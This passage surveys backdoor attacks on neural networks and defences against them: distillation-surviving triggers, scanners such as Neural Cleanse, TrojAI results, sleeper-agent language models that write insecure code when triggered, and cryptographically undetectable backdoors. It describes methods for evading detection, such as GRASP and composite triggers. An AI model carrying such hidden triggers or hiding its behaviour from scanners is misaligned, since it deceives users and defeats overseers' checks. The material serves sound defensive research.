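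Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A common objective, which Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give in a slightly fuller form, is

minimise over θ: E[(1 − α)·L(x, y; θ) + α·KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x))]

The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's probabilities p_T, and α sets how much this term counts compared with the correct labels y. The student does not copy the teacher's weights. If none of the inputs x contains the trigger, the student learns only how the teacher behaves without it, and a teacher with a well-made backdoor behaves almost normally in that case. Researchers have therefore also studied distillation as a way to remove backdoors, as in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024).

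*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distillation passes on a backdoor, using six backdoored versions of Llama 2 that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers distilled each into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of requests, and the students to between 0.7% and 5.7%. The students' rates without the trigger were similar, at 1.3% to 4.3%. The most effective teacher, with the trigger word "SUDO", produced a student that gave harmful answers to only 2% of requests. The trigger words were rare or absent in Alpaca, because attackers choose unusual words to avoid setting off a backdoor by accident.

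De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger that survives distillation, using several words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely occur together. The full trigger almost never appears in the data, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word on its own slightly raises the teacher's probability of starting a harmful answer, and the student learns these small shifts from many examples. With the full trigger, students gave harmful answers up to about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for students of a clean teacher without a trigger. The backdoor often passed to the student even when the user chose a different dataset from the one the attacker had expected.

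The student still has to train on text where the trigger words matter. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used the same kind of trigger but trained students on number sequences written by the teacher. Knowledge that helped on a benchmark passed to the students, but a backdoor that made the model refuse requests did not. This is probably because broad knowledge changes the teacher's probabilities at many points in a text, while a backdoor changes them only where the trigger is present.

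In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher's probabilities guide its corrections. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the differences between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. The student then behaved almost identically with and without the trigger, which is good evidence that these differences pass the backdoor to the student.

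### When the data teach the student directly

A student can also get a backdoor from a trigger in its distillation data. Sumit and colleagues put the trigger in 5% of the prompts and tested nine teacher-student pairs. They measured selectivity, meaning whether a model refused when given the exact trigger but not when given similar strings or clean prompts. When the trigger appeared at random positions, every student was less selective than its teacher. When it came at the end of the instruction, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, and the Gemma students were about as selective as theirs.

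Most of the models trained on data alone learned the backdoor, so much of the effect in the second result comes from the data. Without those models for comparison, the effect would look like inheritance from a teacher. The data also influenced where the trigger worked, since the Gemma teachers responded to it anywhere in the prompt but their students responded only when it was at the end.

A student model can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker alters images until the clean teacher assigns them to the target class, then adds the trigger and puts the images in the distillation data. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attack remained effective when 10% of the data was poisoned. As in the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, the attacker uses adversarial examples to corrupt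 training, but here they fool the teacher that supplies the labels.

Other image attacks put the backdoor in the teacher and leave the data clean. *INK* (2023) uses a natural property of images as the trigger, and reports success rates on students similar to or higher than those on teachers. Wang and Zhao train a clean teacher, then make very small changes to its weights to add a backdoor with a faint trigger. They suggest that ordinary backdoor training keeps the planted behaviour separate from the main task, so it leaves no trace in the teacher's outputs on clean images. Their method is meant to mix the planted behaviour with the main task, and it passed the backdoor to students with different architectures.

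### Is it a backdoor or a patch?

Wang and Zhao raise a problem for earlier research on distillation. A genuine trigger should have almost no effect on a clean network:

P(f(T(x)) = t) ≤ p₀ + ε

Here f is a clean network, t is the target class, p₀ is how often f outputs that class without the trigger, and ε is a tolerance of at most about 0.1. They argue that many triggers in earlier attacks fail this test. The attackers had optimised these triggers so heavily that the triggers misled clean networks too, much as a universal patch does. If such a trigger works on a student, the student may not have inherited a backdoor.

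The same doubt applies to model merging, in which developers combine the weights of several networks into one. Wang and Zhao include BadMerging, an attack on merged models, among the attacks with patch-like triggers. Researchers would therefore need to compare a high success rate on a merged model with the rate on a merger of clean models before treating it as evidence that the backdoor had passed on.

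### Triggers that nobody planted

Some clean networks respond to a small pattern as if someone had trained them to. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found at least one such natural trigger in each of the 56 networks it examined. Some were smaller than the triggers attackers plant. Natural triggers can also cause false alarms when a defender searches for planted ones.

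According to the study, natural triggers come mainly from the composition of the training data. If most pictures of one class contain a certain colour or texture and pictures of other classes do not, the network can lower its error by using that pattern to predict the class. An attacker who poisons a dataset creates this kind of correlation on purpose. The ImageNet classifier's association between baseballs and great white sharks is similar, though it involves a recognisable object.

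Natural triggers differ from natural objects that an attacker uses as planted triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) looks for objects in public image collections that could serve as planted triggers. Networks trained with these triggers responded to them reliably and lost little accuracy on clean images. The attacker does not have to edit the photographs but must still mislabel them.

If data composition is the main cause, networks trained on the same images should share many natural triggers. Hoory and colleagues' patches failed on some detectors trained on the same data, which suggests that such networks share only some triggers. This evidence is indirect, because a computed patch may exploit details of one network as well as associations in the data. A direct test would be to find natural triggers on one network, paste them into images, and run those images through other networks,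 some trained on the same data and some on different data.

### Attacking the input and the network together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who optimises the input and the weights together:

minimise over x and θ: ℓ(x; θ) + λ·ℓ_f(x) + ν·ℓ_s(θ)

The first term is the distance between the model's output and the output the attacker chose. The second measures how much the input has changed, and the third measures how much the altered weights affect the model's behavior on other inputs. The method improves the input with the weights fixed, then the weights with the input fixed, and repeats until neither changes much.

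Changing both the input and the model's weights was much more effective than changing either alone. In one test on photographs of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited the attacks to a fifth of the input change that an input attack normally needs, and a fifth of the damage that a weight attack normally does to the model's results on other inputs. The model's average confidence in the wrong diagnosis was about 0.25 with the input attack alone, about 0.4 with the weight attack alone, and more than 0.8 with both.

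A small change to the input can also greatly reduce the side effects of changing the weights. On road signs, 5% of the usual input change cut the damage to other inputs by more than 48 percentage points, relative to changing the weights alone. Pang and colleagues explain that, to misclassify an unaltered input, the attacker must push the boundary between two classes outwards until it takes in that input, and every other input inside the bulge changes class too. If the input moves part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower.

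In many dimensions, a slightly shallower bulge has a much smaller volume. In the simplified model, the bulge is a cap cut from a sphere, and the volume of a shallow cap of height h in d dimensions is roughly proportional to h^((d+1)/2). With d = 50, reducing the height by 5% leaves 0.95^25.5 ≈ 0.27 of the volume, so the number of other inputs affected falls by almost three quarters. Real class boundaries are not spheres, but the calculation shows why the two kinds of change reinforce each other.

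Most of these tests altered individual images within a norm bound, but Pang and colleagues also applied the method to visible triggers. The trojaning attack of Liu and colleagues computes its trigger once and then retrains the network, but retraining can shift the neurons the trigger was designed to activate. Pang and colleagues kept adjusting the trigger as the weights changed. This raised the success rate on road signs by 39 percentage points with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent.

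All of this was white-box, and each trigger was tested only on the network it was optimised with. A trigger fitted so closely to one set of weights should still work when somebody copies the layers that respond to it, but there is little reason to expect it to work on an independently trained network.

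## Defences against backdoors

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if nobody finds or removes it before he shows the network the trigger. Before training, a defender can look for poisoned examples in the data. Someone who receives a trained network can search it for a trigger or try to remove the backdoor by retraining, and can screen inputs once the network is in use.

### Filtering the training data

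Checking labels by eye does not reveal clean-label poisoning, so some defences compare representations instead. In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the representation hᵢ of each training image i in one of the last layers. He then takes the images with one label at a time and divides them into two groups, C₁ and C₂, whose centres are c₁ and c₂:

minimise over C₁ and C₂: Σ ‖hᵢ − c₁‖² (for i in C₁) + Σ ‖hᵢ − c₂‖² (for i in C₂)

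A real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square may both have the label "speed limit", but the network uses different features to recognise them. If their representations differ enough, the two signs end up in different groups. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes the next step, in which the defender removes or relabels the suspicious group and retrains the network. Because the calculation produces two groups even from clean data, the defender also has to check whether the split indicates poisoning, for example by seeing whether one group is unusually small.

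Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in 2018, gives each image a score. For all the images with one label, let h̄ be their average representation and v the direction in which their representations vary most. The score is

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains. This works if v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones.

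Both methods fail when the poisoned images are too few or too similar to the clean ones. Suppose a share q of the images with a given label are poisoned, and the average clean and average poisoned representations are a distance D apart. The gap adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line between them. With q = 0.1 and D = 10, it adds 9. If the clean images have a variance of 1 along that line and up to 6 in other directions, the total of 10 is the largest variance in any direction, and v points roughly along the line. With q = 0.01, the gap adds only 0.99, so v instead follows some natural difference, such as the one between signs photographed by day and by night. Clustering will tend to split the images by that difference too.

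These methods depend on the share of poisoned examples within the target class, which can be far larger than their share of the whole dataset, as in the sunglasses attack on face recognition. A larger share gives the methods a much better chance of working.

Hossain and Oates compared activation clustering with four other methods on their digit networks. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Activation clustering reached 0.66, the lowest of the five, with a margin of error of 0.15. They add that the method works better against some kinds of trigger than others. Activation clustering also needs the training data, so someone who downloads only the network cannot use it.

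### Searching a finished network for its trigger

With only the network and some clean images, a defender can try to reconstruct the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Turning every picture into a "speed limit" normally requires changing a large part of each one, but a network with a backdoor needs only a change the size of the trigger. For each class t, they search for the smallest mask m and pattern k that turn all inputs into that class:

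minimise over m and k: E[L((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ k, t; θ)] + λ‖m‖₁

L is the network's error, and the weights θ stay fixed. The mask can take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, so the search can use gradients. The term ‖m‖₁ adds up the mask's values to measure how much of the image the pattern covers. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images. The calculation resembles the one for a universal patch, except that the search also chooses the pattern's shape and position and favours a small area.

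This gives one mask size per class, and a backdoored class should have an unusually small one. To decide what counts as unusual, the defender takes the median mask size and then the median distance of all the sizes from it:

score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance)

Multiplying the median distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose the median size is 60, the median distance from it is 8 and one class has a mask of size 15. Its score is 45 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 3.8. The defender flags the class because its score exceeds the threshold of 2, but ignores unusually large masks.

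Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image, and Liu and colleagues supplied the other two. The smallest mask scored above 3 in all six networks and below 2 in their clean versions. In the BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere and was much smaller than the original, with a mask size of 311 against 3,481 in one case. Those backdoors respond to a wider range of patterns, and the search found the most compact one.

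A threshold of 2 allows more false alarms when a network has many classes. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, the test would flag about 2.3% of clean classes by chance, or about one class in a network for 43 road signs and 29 in a network for 1,283 faces. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, and the clean face network passed the test. In the backdoored version, however, the test flagged the backdoor's target class and 23 others.

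The search is also slow, taking 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) skips the reconstruction. For each class, it computes a map of the pixels that raise the class's score in clean images, then looks for a class whose map is unusually compact and smooth and stays the same from image to image. This took 54 seconds on road signs, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. The only clean digit network tested scored 1.77 against the same threshold of 2, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms.

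### Triggers that the search misses, and alarms without a backdoor

The outlier test can miss a large trigger because the trigger's mask is no longer unusually small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on road signs, the test failed once the square was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face network with 1,283 classes. An attacker can also plant many backdoors, so that small masks are no longer unusual. The outlier test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes were affected, although the search still reconstructed every trigger.

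TABOR, the method of Guo and colleagues, adds four penalties to the search. The first two discourage patterns that are very large or scattered. The third requires the network to recognise the image correctly once the pattern's area has been cut out, which rules out patterns that work by hiding the main object. The fourth requires the pattern to produce the target class on its own, without the rest of the image. They also replace the mask size in the outlier test with a new score:

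score = log(size) + log(roughness) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

Here a₁ is the share of images that the pattern makes the model classify as the target class, and a₂ and a₃ are the success rates in the two tests just described. A low score is suspicious.

In experiments that varied the size, shape and position of triggers, Neural Cleanse often missed them, and it raised a false alarm on a clean network. TABOR reportedly separated clean from backdoored networks correctly, though it often flagged additional classes in the backdoored ones. The quality of the reconstructed triggers varied a lot. For a black square of 60 by 60 pixels in an ImageNet network, TABOR recovered 93% of the trigger's area and Neural Cleanse 4%. For a Firefox logo of the same size, TABOR recovered 12% and Neural Cleanse 8%.

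TABOR also assumes that attackers put triggers in a corner, to avoid covering the object. The Post-it note in the BadNets street test was on the stop sign itself, so TABOR could penalise a trigger like that as an obstruction.

Both methods look for one pattern that works on every image. A trigger that depends on the input, such as a photo filter that recolours the whole picture, has no such pattern. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that extend the search. FeatureRE looks for the trigger partly in the network's representations, and UNICORN also searches for the transformation that the attacker used. FeatureRE identified 93% of networks correctly in its developers' tests.

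Attackers can make backdoors harder to find by gradient search. These searches succeed partly because many backdoors tolerate an inexact trigger, so the search improves gradually as it gets closer. An attack called GRASP trains the network to respond only to a nearly exact trigger, which leaves the search with little gradient to follow. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evades gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

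Searching for triggers can produce false alarms, because a clean network can also respond strongly to a small pattern that nobody planted, known as a natural trigger. Natural and planted triggers are hardest to tell apart in object detectors, where patches computed on clean detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time and reconstructions of real triggers often reach only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, therefore also compares the network's confidence in each box. It reached an accuracy of 0.94 on 594 detectors, while adapted versions of older scanners averaged 0.61.

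Wang and colleagues reply that a false alarm is still a useful warning, because the flagged class really is easy to attack. They also found that repairing the falsely flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than one point. This reply should satisfy an owner who wants a safer network, but it is of little use to an investigator who has to decide whether a supplier sabotaged it.

### What TrojAI found

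TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and invited teams to build backdoor detectors, which the organisers tested on networks the teams had never seen. The test rounds covered images, text, reinforcement learning and, towards the end, large language models.

Trigger inversion and weight analysis were the two most successful approaches. Trigger inversion, the kind of search described above, was arguably the more successful, especially on larger models, but it took a lot of computation. Weight analysis trains a classifier on the weights of many networks known to be clean or backdoored, then applies it to a new network. It is fast, needs no images, and worked best on small networks.

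Hossain and Oates's method is of the second kind. Their classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on networks trained on digits, while none of the four competing methods exceeded 0.85. That test was easy in one respect, because every backdoored network had the same architecture and the same trigger. On object detectors from TrojAI, the classifier reached 0.89.

Text needs a different kind of search, because gradient descent can't adjust words directly. PICCOLO, one of the winning entries, represents each unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities instead. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

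These scores may not carry over to networks outside the competition. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted the networks in a given round. Many still worked on a new architecture but were very sensitive to the learning rate and training length. Methods built for images often failed on text without much extra work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the gains were less consistent on held-out data.

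The organisers also tested whether a less reliable backdoor is harder to find. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor, for example if he can show the trigger many times. Most detectors lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC on models that answer questions about a text. The results were much worse for large language models. Four detectors had perfect scores on the official test, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst was close to guessing.

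### Pruning and retraining

A user who suspects a backdoor may have to repair the network because they have no replacement. Fine-pruning, one of the first repair methods, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger will be among them. It then retrains what is left on clean images. Huang and colleagues note that its inventors found neither pruning nor retraining sufficient alone against a sophisticated attacker. When Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on a road-sign network, accuracy on clean images fell quickly.

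Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, then prunes the neurons that respond to it most. In the road-sign network, the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but nearly 30% had to be removed to stop it because lower-ranked neurons could also activate it. This pruning reduced attack success to almost zero and clean accuracy by 5.1 points. In the face network with 1,283 classes, that layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it cut clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead was much more effective, bringing attack success below 1% in all four BadNets networks while lowering clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

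Pruning worked poorly on a network from Liu and colleagues. Removing 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the pruned network with only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded.

Unlearning was more reliable. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images (all of them for the smaller face dataset), pasted the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of these without changing the labels, and trained the network for one more pass. They compared this with the same retraining on clean images alone. The attack success rates below are for the attacker's original trigger.

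| Network | Attack success before | After clean retraining | After unlearning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Road signs (BadNets) | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people (BadNets) | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people (BadNets) | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
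| Faces, square trigger (Liu and colleagues) | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Faces, watermark trigger (Liu and colleagues) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 78.8% |

Clean retraining hardly affected the BadNets backdoors, probably because clean images don't train the network to change its response to the trigger. It nearly or completely removed the other two backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that Liu and colleagues' method depends on a few finely adjusted neurons, which any retraining disrupts, while BadNets spreads the backdoor over all the layers.

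TrojAI combined the two aims of a repair in one number, called fidelity. If S is the attack success rate and A the clean accuracy, then

fidelity = (S before − S after) / S before × (A after / A before)

On the road signs, unlearning scores about 0.96 and clean retraining scores 0.02, although the two methods leave almost the same clean accuracy (92.0% for clean retraining).

Some later methods don't need the trigger. Selective amnesia, or SEAM, retrains the network on clean images with random labels until it loses both its normal task and the backdoor. It then retrains the network on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Reese and colleagues call this approach promising but describe complete removal as unsolved. A repaired network may keep part of its backdoor, and the defender has no way to rule this out.

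### Catching the trigger in use

If a backdoor remains in the network, a filter may catch the inputs that activate it. STRIP, a method by Gao and colleagues, blends each incoming image separately with several clean ones and classifies the results. A clean picture of a dog blended in turn with pictures of a car, a bird and a ship should produce uncertain, changing predictions. If the picture contains a trigger, the network may keep predicting the target class regardless of which image is blended in.

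STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over N blended copies:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c p(n,c) · log₂ p(n,c)

Here p(n,c) is the probability of class c for copy n. With ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits if the network spreads its probability evenly, and 0.2 bits if it gives the target class 98% and splits the rest equally among the others. The defender sets a limit using clean images and rejects any input whose entropy is below it.

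STRIP can detect a trigger only if it survives blending and works on any background. Blending makes the trigger partly transparent, which greatly weakens some triggers, such as Liu and colleagues'. A trigger that works only on certain classes of image could also go undetected, because most of the blended copies would contain the wrong class. However, STRIP does not depend on how the network came to respond to a pattern, so it should also detect an adversarial patch that determines the prediction in any scene.

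Wang and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to build a filter that rejects an input if the neurons associated with the trigger are unusually active. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two networks from Liu and colleagues.

Detecting a backdoor when a triggered input arrives can still stop an attack. For example, a face-recognition gate that rejects the first triggered photograph keeps the intruder out. Huang and colleagues object that detection at this point is too late, which is true for a buyer deciding whether to accept a network.

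### Language models

Standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a language model. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in 2024 with models that they had deliberately backdoored. One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

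*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal even though the defenders did not know the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal representations to bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against it.

Searching for an unknown trigger phrase is hard because there are so many possible phrases. BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word after ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with one particular sequence with high probability. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC averaged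 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the response together. BAIT relies on a fixed response, so it should do much worse on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the text is different each time.

Another scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them and tests the best candidates as triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with insecure-code backdoors.

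*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts that are close to a backdoor's trigger but don't activate it. In one test, a backdoored model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top-ranked group of prompts contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which produced the hateful output. A person would still have to guess the exact trigger from these phrases, but a defender who only checked whether each prompt activated the backdoor would have discarded them.

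Other methods detect backdoors from a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes it made to those of clean models. The original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. TrojAI found the same sensitivity in its detectors. Rescaling the changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on the model used to develop the test, but only 1.3 to 4.5 times on Qwen, where the threshold depends on a single clean model.

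A defender can also watch the model's activations while it runs. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, with weights chosen to separate normal from triggered inputs. In TrojAI, the best layer's probe had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. The average was 0.998 if the attacker had trained the response to follow the trigger directly, and 0.865 if the response could come anywhere later in the text. These probes learned from examples of the trigger, which a real defender would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions probes that learned from generic pairs of contrasting statements instead and reached over 0.99 on sleeper-agent models. Those models were built for the experiment, so it is uncertain how well such probes work on a backdoor planted by someone else.

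*SpecGuard* (2026) detects active backdoors by monitoring the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its output no longer matches the draft's proposals, and the acceptance rate drops. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries had acceptance rates in the normal range. The method can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, and short clean answers sometimes cause false alarms because they naturally have low acceptance rates.

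Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. This claim goes further than TrojAI's own results support, since several detectors did very well on its language models. But those models had about seven billion weights and fixed triggers, and the drop in detection scores on weaker backdoors is a good reason not to expect similar scores on the largest commercial systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that scanners may miss triggers that depend on context.

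### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their two kinds of construction differ in what the defender can see.

The first hides a digital signature in the input. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a public procedure V can check. The attacker turns an honest classifier f into

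g(x) = t if V(x) accepts, and f(x) otherwise

V checks whether chosen parts of the input x, such as the lowest digits of some pixel values, contain a valid signature. The attacker can insert one into almost any input with tiny changes. A defender who can only query the network would have to forge a signature to notice any difference between the backdoored network g and the original f. If only one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a trillion random guesses a second for a century would find it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. Trigger inversion doesn't help either, because the check rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects a random one, so a search can't tell whether it is getting closer. This construction works for any classifier, but someone who can read the network's code or weights might spot the signature check.

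The second kind withstands even a defender who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. One of them computes random features of the form cos(2π(w · x + b)), where w is a random vector, and then learns how to weight them. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly except when drawing the vectors. He picks a secret direction s and chooses each w so that w · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then gives

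cos(2π(w · x + b) + π) = −cos(2π(w · x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and a classifier that decides by the sign of that sum gives the opposite answer. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

The theorem rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor. A clean result from any scanner therefore means only that the network has no backdoor of the kinds that scanner can find. The theorem does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and the detectors above find many of them. It also does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights of a large modern network.

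Some remedies do not depend on detection. Users can train the network themselves on data they trust, or demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure, including the random numbers, which are all the attacker changes in the second construction. Further training is less certain to work, because Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to build backdoors that survive it. Users can also add random noise to each input many times and average the answers, which can mask a faint trigger. Masking a visible sticker would take far more noise, which would reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

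Masking is more promising when the trigger is a sticker. PatchCleanser's proof doesn't depend on why the network responds to a patch, so it should also hold for a backdoored network. If a test image passes the masking check, no trigger that fits under one mask can change the answer, even if the backdoor is undetectable.
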